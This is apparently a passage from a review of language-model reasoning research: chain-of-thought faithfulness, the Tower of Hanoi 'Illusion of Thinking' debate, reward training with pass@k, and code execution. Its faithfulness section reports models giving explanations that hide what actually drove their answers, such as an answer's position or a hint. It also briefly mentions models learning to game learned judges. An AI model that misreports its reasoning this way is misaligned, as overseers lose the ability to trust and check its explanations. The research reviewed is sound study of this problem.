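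*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, October 2026), an experiment on code for data analysis, found no general advantage either. Four mid-sized models answered 304 questions about databases, each in three phrasings, in two programming languages. In some conditions the models first had to write eight steps in English, pseudocode or code-like notation. The researchers ran 252 tests comparing these conditions, and some controls, with direct answers. None showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, but with 304 questions per test, a gain of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

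Two of the four models had a separate setting for hidden reasoning, and the experiment found that changing it made a difference in 16 of 96 comparisons. When Gemma 4 was not allowed to write visible steps, turning on hidden reasoning raised its Python score from 19.7 to 26.3 percent.

The words "think step by step" have lost most of their value because models now learn in training to reason this way without being asked, but the reasoning itself matters a great deal. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told four recent models to answer problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament without any explicit reasoning. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 3 to 10 percent right, while Gemini 3 Flash got 50 percent.

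### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Better scores with a chain do not prove that its content is responsible. The extra tokens might help just by giving the model more computation, or the chain might be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Researchers test these possibilities by replacing the chain, cutting it short or corrupting it.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested two replacements for chain-of-thought prompting. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it gave its answer before its reasoning. Both did about as well as prompting without a chain of thought, so for those models the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer.

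Dots can help a model that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, it learned to solve lists that it could not solve otherwise. The dots give the network more positions at which to check triples in parallel, although identical dots carry no results forward. Training the model to use the dots was hard, and the training data had to include examples with suitable working written out.

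Researchers can test when a model's answer becomes fixed by cutting its chain of thought short. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found large differences between tasks. On algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time. On some sets of general-knowledge and school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so most of that reasoning came after the answer was already fixed.

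Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the same idea into a score for how much the chain affects the answer. They cut the chain after every token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full chain. If the two match from the beginning, the score is zero. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers only. The score fell during training on 19 of the tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18.

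The likely reason is that the model did not need a chain for these tasks. Training it to answer directly worked about as well on tasks where the score ended up low. The chains reliably became more important when accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues also made the model depend on its chain by first fine-tuning it on a small set of good chains. Adding a reward for dependence worked too, and did not reduce accuracy.

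Su and colleagues reported a larger effect from cutting chains short. They limited each model to a fraction of the tokens it normally used on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. At half the usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 percent with a chain and 53 percent when told not to reason. The researchers suggest that broken chains mislead the model. But a model that reaches its limit in the middle of a chain may never state an answer, which seems a better explanation for the complete failure of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek at a tenth of the usual length. The effect varies greatly between models, and Grok 4.1 still scored 83 percent at a tenth.

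In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues went furthest in corrupting the steps. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes by first writing a record of a standard search algorithm's steps. The models often produced a correct path after an invalid record. The researchers then trained other models on records that belonged to different mazes. These models did about as well, and on some unfamiliar kinds of maze they did better, so the records cannot have helped by describing a search of the maze being solved.

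Leelar and colleagues found something similar in ordinary language models, which did no worse with reasoning borrowed from another question than with relevant steps. Models given a reasoning template with its words scrambled even did slightly better than models that answered directly. But sensible steps had not helped in that experiment, so there was little benefit to lose by replacing them with nonsense.

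These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model relies on its chain when it can't do the task in a single pass, as in Xu and colleagues' digit-counting test, but it can ignore the chain when it already has the answer. The maze results also show that some networks can learn to use the extra tokens without relying on their apparent meaning.

### Useful working, poor explanation

Even when a chain of thought determines the answer, it can omit what led the model to write it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A), and then asked a new question. The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations gave reasons for (A) based on the question's content and almost never mentioned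 the pattern.

In such a case, the chain may well have affected the answer, because a model that has written three sentences in favour of (A) is more likely to choose it. But the position of the earlier answers influenced what the model wrote in those sentences. Readers of the chain can't see that influence because it acted inside the forward passes, each of which performs a large computation but outputs only one token. The chain can therefore lead the model to (A) without showing why the model argued for (A) in the first place.

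Reasoning models mention such influences somewhat more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

A model can also describe a method it did not use. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. One path estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

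How much this matters depends on why someone is reading the chain. A mathematician can check a written proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on what happened inside the network. But someone checking whether an AI system is misleading its users needs the chain to reveal the system's motives. sevdeawesome argues that oversight would be much easier if models needed to reason in writing to produce new ideas. The evidence from cutting chains gives some support for such a need on hard problems, where models do depend on what they write, but none on easy decisions, which a model can make without writing anything down.

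### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A stronger criticism is that chains of thought only replay familiar patterns, so they fail when a problem gets long or unfamiliar. The best-known evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They wanted to avoid benchmark problems that models might have seen in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator.

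One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The others involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

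The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that did not write long chains of thought, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The best models reached that point at around eight to ten discs on the Tower of Hanoi.

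Two further observations seemed to show something worse than ordinary mistakes. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi also did not help, even though they only had to follow it. Performance varied strangely between puzzles too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11.

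Alex Lawsen, with Claude Opus listed as co-author, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The decisive objection was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' inability to solve it as a failure of reasoning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated the test with solvable versions in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs.

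Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to print their moves, and sometimes wrote that they were stopping for that reason. This can explain only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the full solution for ten discs takes about 10,000, well within the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek were allowed, while the solution for 13 discs would exceed the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by asking for a few moves at a time, and models still went wrong at around eight discs. However, Lawsen reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs, so they evidently knew the method but had trouble carrying it out move by move.

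A small, steady error rate would be enough to produce most of the collapse. Here, unlike in most writing, one illegal move ruins the whole answer, so the formula from the discussion of compounding errors roughly applies. With a 1 percent chance of error on each move:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 percent |
| 7 | 127 | 28 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 8 percent |
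| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 percent |

Nothing in this calculation changes at eight discs, yet its graph drops sharply. The calculation doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Perhaps the models had learned to stop early on tasks that looked too long.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this reading most directly in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, work on a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy and the current position and returned a single move, and software chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. The system made no mistakes. People had supplied the strategy and split up the task, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could find a solution itself. But it does show that the collapse comes from running one long chain without checks rather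 than from an inability to take the steps.

### The "mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues made the case about unfamiliar problems in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained very small transformers from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other rearranged the letters. The training examples showed the result of each step, and the models learned them perfectly.

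The researchers then tested problems that combined the operations in a way that was absent from training, and accuracy dropped almost to zero. Strings of a new length caused similar failures. Some chains followed a familiar sequence of steps but ended in the wrong answer. A little fine-tuning on the new combination quickly restored accuracy. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

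The conclusion is well supported for these networks, but its implications for large language models are much less clear. Training on only two operations does little to make a network learn what operations in general have in common. A large language model is trained on much of the web, which contains a great many procedures combined in many different ways. Even small networks do not always fail like this. In the experiments on swapping five objects, transformers learned to handle longer problems by training on their own written solutions.

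### What later models have overtaken

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes later results that are hard to reconcile with the Apple paper. Soon after the paper appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Mathematicians had looked for a solution without finding one, so the model had none to recall. Whatever mix of recall and recombination produces these chains, it can reach new results, and the broad claim that written reasoning works only on familiar problems is therefore out of date.

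Some of the numbers are also out of date, including the scores on school arithmetic and the rule that only models with about 100 billion weights benefit from writing out steps. The finding that models are weak at long, exact procedures is less dated. GPT-5, for example, had trouble with binary addition even when it could reason in writing.

Success at hard problems does not refute the findings about unfaithful explanations. A model can prove a theorem in its chain of thought and, on the next question, choose an option because of its position in a list without mentioning that reason.

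## Rewarding correct answers: new abilities or better use of old ones

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers can let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that end in a correct answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where "verifiable" means that an automatic check, rather than a person's opinion, decides whether an answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

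### Learning from a group of attempts

The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, each ending in an answer. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs tests if the answer is code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the chains that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, gives each chain a score called its advantage:

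advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four chains for 4,817 × 3,962 and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Chain | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,084,954 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 19,084,854 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 19,074,954 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 18,084,954 | 0 | −0.58 |

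The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make every token of chain 1 more probable in its context and every token of the other chains less probable. If three of the four chains had been right, each correct chain would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

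Every token in a chain gets the same advantage. If chain 1 made a mistake and later corrected it, the update makes the mistake more probable too.

The update resembles next-token training, except that the model wrote the tokens itself and the reward determines whether they become more or less probable. The model still produces its output one token at a time, but the target is now a correct answer rather than the text a person would have written. The reward depends only on the answer, so a bizarre chain of thought gets full reward if it ends in the right one. The model also gets practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get under teacher forcing.

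### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure case of training by reward. The company started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and used reward alone, without first showing the model any worked solutions. It prompted the model to reason and then answer, and gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The company didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to get high scores from such judges without doing the task well.

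The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME competition problems. Taking the most common answer from several samples raised this to 86.7 percent. Its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. (Longer chains do not always do more work, since Yu and colleagues found that training on answers alone can leave a model's answer independent of its chain.)

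DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so the chains that worked best evidently differed somewhat from what a person would have written.

We can't tell from these scores whether training taught the model new methods or made it choose its better existing ones more often, because the base model already solved some of the problems some of the time.

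### One try and many tries

To separate these possibilities, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. A model that fails almost every time may therefore already be able to write a correct solution.

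Here are some invented results for a base model that has a 1 percent chance on every problem in a test, and for two ways that training might change it:

| Chance of success per try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 1 percent on every problem | 1 percent | 92 percent |
| Trained: 50 percent on every problem | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Trained: 90 percent on half the problems, 0 on the rest | 45 percent | 50 percent |

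Both kinds of training greatly improve the score for a single try. But in the last row, training has concentrated the model's successes on half of the problems, and the model no longer solves the other half.

Pass@k measures what a model can produce, not how useful it is. If nobody can check the answers, one correct answer among 256 has little value, and raising single-try accuracy from 1 to 50 percent is a very large improvement.

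### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version after 128 tries.

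The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
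| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped about as much on new problems as on the training problems. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, while pass@256 kept falling on both. But when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 on the new problems level with the base model's or very slightly above it.

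With so many tries, a model may reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the chains behind the rarest successes. On AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time, they found at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge. This check can miss errors. In one chain that they print as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the final answer of 73 is right. The programming results show the same pattern and are more reliable, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

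In that flawed chain, the base model twice writes that its equations make no sense and starts again before reaching its answer. A model can therefore reconsider a step without any reward training, although this behavior looked like a discovery in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Their argument from perplexity is weaker. Perplexity is the average loss in another form, and a perplexity of 1.2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1/1.2, or 0.83. On two AIME problems, the trained model's chains had low perplexity under the base model, and the researchers concluded that the base model could already produce such chains. But the earlier example of a 1,000-token solution shows that a good average can hide a few improbable tokens that decide the outcome. A chain can therefore resemble the base model's usual writing even if that model would rarely reach the answer.

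A model trained to imitate chains of thought written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of tries. This training, called distillation, uses the ordinary next-token objective. In these experiments, then, models became able to solve new problems by learning to predict a better reasoner's text, but not by being rewarded for their own correct answers.

### The "invisible leash"

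*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used more tries and checked which questions a model gained or lost. One of the models was ProRL, a small model given unusually long reward training. With thousands of tries per question, ProRL and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 of 3,404 questions. ProRL solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Each of the other seven models also lost more questions than it gained overall. Chance affects which rare successes turn up in a sample, but it should not favour the starting model so consistently.

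The starting model in this comparison had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so it was not strictly a base model. It also often gave answers in the wrong format, so the researchers had to adjust their checks to avoid counting these as failures.

Individual puzzles show how much depends on the number of tries:

| Puzzle | Tries | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4 percent | 28 percent |
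| | 1,024 | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 1 | 0 percent | 88 percent |
| | 1,024 | 41 percent | 100 percent |
| | 4,096 | 90 percent | 100 percent |

Wu and colleagues classify the graph puzzle as a gain. After a hundred tries, the trained model would have seemed to have an ability that the starting model largely lacked, but after 4,096 tries most of the difference between the two models had disappeared.

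A simple theorem sets a strict limit on what an idealised learner can gain from rewards for correct answers. Suppose that training treats every possible chain of thought as a separate item with its own probability. A chain with probability zero never appears in a sample, so it never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero. Training can then only shift probability among chains that the starting model could already write.

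The theorem hardly constrains real models. As Wu and colleagues point out, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite chain has some chance of appearing. The sampling software used in a test can introduce real zeros that the network itself doesn't produce. Both studies kept only the most likely tokens at each step, just enough to make up 95 percent of the probability, so a chain that needed a discarded token could not appear, however many tries the model got.

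A model's chance of answering a question correctly can be above zero but still far too small to help in training. DeepSeek sampled 16 chains per question and went through its problems about 1.6 times, so a typical question produced about 26 chains. If the model's chance on a question stayed at 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one correct chain would be about 2.5 percent. Most such questions would never have produced a correct chain to reward. The practical limits are therefore how many chains developers can sample and how widely the model explores.

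The same mathematics shows that rewarding correct answers does not by itself have to make a model lose any solutions. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal way to raise the average reward, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the starting model, multiplies the probability of every correct chain by the same factor. If correct chains make up 1 percent of the total, for example, a factor of 50 brings them to 50 percent. The correct chains keep their relative proportions, and pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses in the experiments must therefore arise because real training departs from this ideal. Reduced variety is part of the cause, but Yue and colleagues found that making a trained model's output as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

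Real training also differs from the ideal because all of a network's chains share the same weights, which can help. An update that makes the network better at carrying digits affects every chain that involves carrying, including chains for problems it has never solved.

### Putting known steps together

This is the basis for arguing that reward training creates new abilities, as Yuan and colleagues did in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They argued that language models learn new skills by composing old ones. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a possible explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026). They invented four small systems of rules so that models could not have seen the problems before. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, each state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, wrapping around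 after Z. Counting A as 0, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB.

The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed some of the 800 in all 128 tries. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of those failed problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6 percent was about 60 percent.

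Their explanation is that improvements to each step compound by the same formula as errors. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, its chance of getting five in a row right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 increases that chance to about 0.17. The researchers found that a model's success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

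Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present the answer as the checker required. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost much less. The researchers attribute these declines to the objective, which rewards a higher average even if some skills get worse.

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many tries the starting model gets. If it fails all 128 tries at a problem, its true success rate is probably below about 2.3 percent, but not necessarily zero. A problem with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 73 percent chance of going unsolved in 128 tries, but only an 8 percent chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would usually count such a problem as beyond the starting model, while Yue and colleagues, who gave models up to 1,024 tries on some tests, would usually count it as within reach,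 even if the two groups agreed about every probability.

The disagreement becomes less verbal when problems get longer. If the steps are independent, the chances of a perfect solution are:

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 412 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 0.7 | 17 percent | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.95 | 77 percent | 36 percent |

Nobody could draw enough samples to get a 20-step solution from the model in the first row. If training on short problems raises its success rate on each step to 0.95, it will solve more than a third of 20-step problems. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it seems reasonable to call the result a new ability, because no practical amount of sampling could have achieved it before.

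But this novelty is limited. In these tests, the problem lists the elements to combine, so the model does not have to work out which steps to take. A mathematician attempting an open problem usually has to work that out, and making each step more reliable does not help if the model never tries the right steps.

### Problems that the model always fails

A group of attempts that all fail produces no learning, so plain reward training has the least effect on the problems that lie just beyond a model's ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems. Each of three rounds had three stages:

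1. The model attempted each training problem up to 256 times, which sorted the problems by how many tries it needed.
2. A stronger model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems. Ten were among those that took the model more than 32 tries, and ten were among those it had not solved at all. The model learned to reproduce these solutions.
3. Ordinary reward training followed, on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt would fail.

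The researchers applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on MATH500 and two years of AIME problems. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain reward training lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting versions failed a problem in all 256 tries in 538 cases. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 350 cases remained unsolved in total, so the trained models must also have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

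This is good evidence that training which includes reward can give a model new abilities, but weaker evidence that reward alone can. Worked solutions from a stronger model are a small amount of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can add abilities.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-weight model distilled from a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 percent on the 2024 AIME with one try. Wu and colleagues measured 53 percent for an earlier distilled model with 7 billion weights. If the test settings lowered the starting models' scores, for instance by cutting off long chains of thought, part of the improvement may come from recovering abilities the models already had.

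### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides would first have to test the starting model by the same standard. They would give it as many tries as practical, accept correct answers in any clear format, and report the estimated chance of success on each problem. Otherwise "unsolved" could mean very different things. If a model fails all of 128 tries, its success rate is probably below 2.3 percent, but if it fails all of 8,192, the rate is probably below about 0.04 percent. The two sides would also have to count gains and losses separately, because a model can acquire some abilities and lose others while its average stays the same.

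A more informative experiment would use problems that can only be solved by a method absent from both the training text and the rewarded examples. Suppose the trained model found such a method without help from a stronger model, and the starting model would be very unlikely to find it in any feasible number of samples. Better use of old abilities would then not fully explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues have shown part of this for combining given steps into longer sequences, but not for choosing the steps.

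Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and modest amounts of training, so their results may not hold for the far larger systems that proved new theorems in 2026. Those proofs also don't show how much of the systems' ability came from text prediction and how much from reward. To find out, researchers would have to let the base version of the same model attempt the same problems many times.

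Yue and colleagues suspect that the narrowing has to do with current training methods, in which a model makes one attempt and is judged once. They suggest letting a model act, see the result and revise its approach within the same attempt. Models that can run code are able to do this.

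## What running Python code adds

A model with code execution can write a program, have a computer run it, and use the output to decide what to do next. This means it does not have to carry out every step of a solution in its own text.

### One problem through the loop

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, print a full example from a model with 4 billion weights. The problem comes from the 2026 AIME. It asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for some pair of different positive integers a and b. The model noted in words that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then decided simply to try every pair. Its first program, slightly simplified, was:

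```
found = set()
for a in range(1, 100):
    for b in range(a + 1, 100):
        n = a + b + a*b
        if n <= 100:
            found.add(n)
print(len(found))
```

When the model finished writing the program, the software around it paused the model and ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty code can do. The software then added the output, 70, to the model's input, and the model went on predicting tokens from the longer text. It wrote four more programs to check the result. One counted products of two different factors instead, and another listed the 30 numbers that no pair produces. The model then answered 70, which is correct.

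The problem also has a short solution by hand. A number n qualifies if n + 1 is the product of two different whole numbers greater than 1. This fails only when n + 1 is a prime or the square of a prime. There are 26 primes and four such squares (4, 9, 25 and 49) from 2 to 101, which leaves 100 − 30 = 70 qualifying numbers. The program reached the same answer by brute force, without using any facts about primes.

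*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) formally describes this loop as one in which each new piece of text and code depends on the problem and all previous text, code and outputs. Developers often leave the outputs out of the training loss because the model never has to write them. Hwang and colleagues found that including them in the loss made no significant difference.

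The sandbox in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) keeps variables from one program to the next, so a model can build on earlier results. In other systems, each program starts without those variables, and the model has to copy in the values it needs.

### From one program to many

The approach began in a simpler form in November 2022 with two independent papers, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022). Both gave models worked examples whose solutions were short Python programs. For the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the example program set one variable to 5 and another to 2 * 3, then added them. The model wrote a similar program for the new problem, a computer ran it once, and the output was usually the final answer.

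Running code helped most when the numbers were large. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored 65.6 percent on GSM8K with a chain of thought and 72.0 percent with programs. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The chain-of-thought score fell to 23.1 percent, but the score with programs fell only to 61.2 percent. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model worded its reasoning almost identically with small and large numbers, so the errors were usually in the arithmetic rather than the method.

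Running programs improved Codex's GSM8K score more than correcting its arithmetic did. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's chains of thought, its score rose from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, compared with 71.6 percent when Codex wrote programs for Python to run. That score dropped to 60.2 percent when they replaced meaningful variable names with a, b and c. Python runs a program the same way whatever the names are, but Codex writes the program by predicting text, and it did this better when the names linked the numbers to the story.

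Two other systems from this period gave models more control. ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) alternated reasoning with calls to outside tools, so the model could use each result to choose its next step. Toolformer (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) learned from only a handful of demonstrations per tool when to call a calculator, search engine, translation system or calendar, and how to use the result in predicting later tokens. Current agents combine these ideas, writing and running many programs during one task.

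### Writing a program and running it

In principle, a long enough chain of thought can simulate any program, so Python does not extend what a model could ever compute. It makes computation more efficient, and it makes long calculations more reliable because small errors no longer build up.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists mistakes that models made when they worked out a program's output in text. One model evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9. In another case, a loop was set to count down from −11 to 0. It never runs because −11 is already below 0, but Claude treated it as counting up from −11 to −1. Sometimes a model traced the program correctly but then reported a different final result.

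Writing a program might also improve a model's reasoning even if nobody runs it, because the model has to state its method precisely. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, searching graphs and finding short routes, and repeated the whole experiment for a total of three runs. The models either reasoned in words, or wrote a Python program and worked out its output in text. The researchers then ran those programs.

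| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21 percent |
| Writing a program and working out its output in text | 17.37 percent |
| Running the same program in Python | 48.84 percent |

The difference between the first two results is within the margin of error, so writing code instead of English made no measurable difference. Running it nearly tripled the score. Because the last two methods share each program, the researchers could also compare them case by case:

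| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right | 15.76 percent | 1.61 percent |
| Model's own answer wrong | 33.08 percent | 49.55 percent |

When a model had written a correct program, it failed to work out the program's output about two-thirds of the time. It very rarely reached the right answer after writing a faulty program. In an early version of this test in 2022, Gao and colleagues found that Codex scored 72.0 percent on GSM8K when Python ran its programs and 23.2 percent when it had to produce the answers itself.

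All three methods scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting and scheduling tasks. Models like these can write a sorting program, so the zeros are probably due to how the tasks were worded or how the answers were marked. The ten tasks account for only 106 of the problems, so they barely affect the averages.

A more serious limitation is that the six models, among them GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were far from the strongest of 2026. Tong and colleagues tried two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent when it reasoned in words, 41.4 percent when it worked out a program's output in text, and 54.0 percent when Python ran the program. These scores leave out answers that the researchers' software could not parse. If those answers count as failures, the score with Python falls to 50 percent, so running the program adds about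 nine points over working out its output in text, compared with more than thirty for the six weaker models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the software could not parse more than half of the answers that involved code, so its scores of 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 percent come from very different sets of problems.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes in its written calculations, so it gains less from Python on problems of this size. This pattern does not hold for longer calculations.

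### Circuits that need more and more exact work

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a puzzle in which they could increase the amount of calculation without changing the method. The model has to reconstruct a hidden rule that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule consists of many terms. Each term has its own switch and uses three of twelve data bits. It equals 1 if the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

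The model receives all the terms found so far and 32 example rows with their outputs. In every row, the switch for the next term is on and the switches for later terms are off. The model must name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

A smaller version shows the method. Suppose each term uses only two of five data bits, and two terms are already known: switch 1 goes with bits 1 and 2, and switch 2 with bits 3 and 4.

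| Known switches that are on | Data bits equal to 1 | Output | Known terms equal to 1 | New term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

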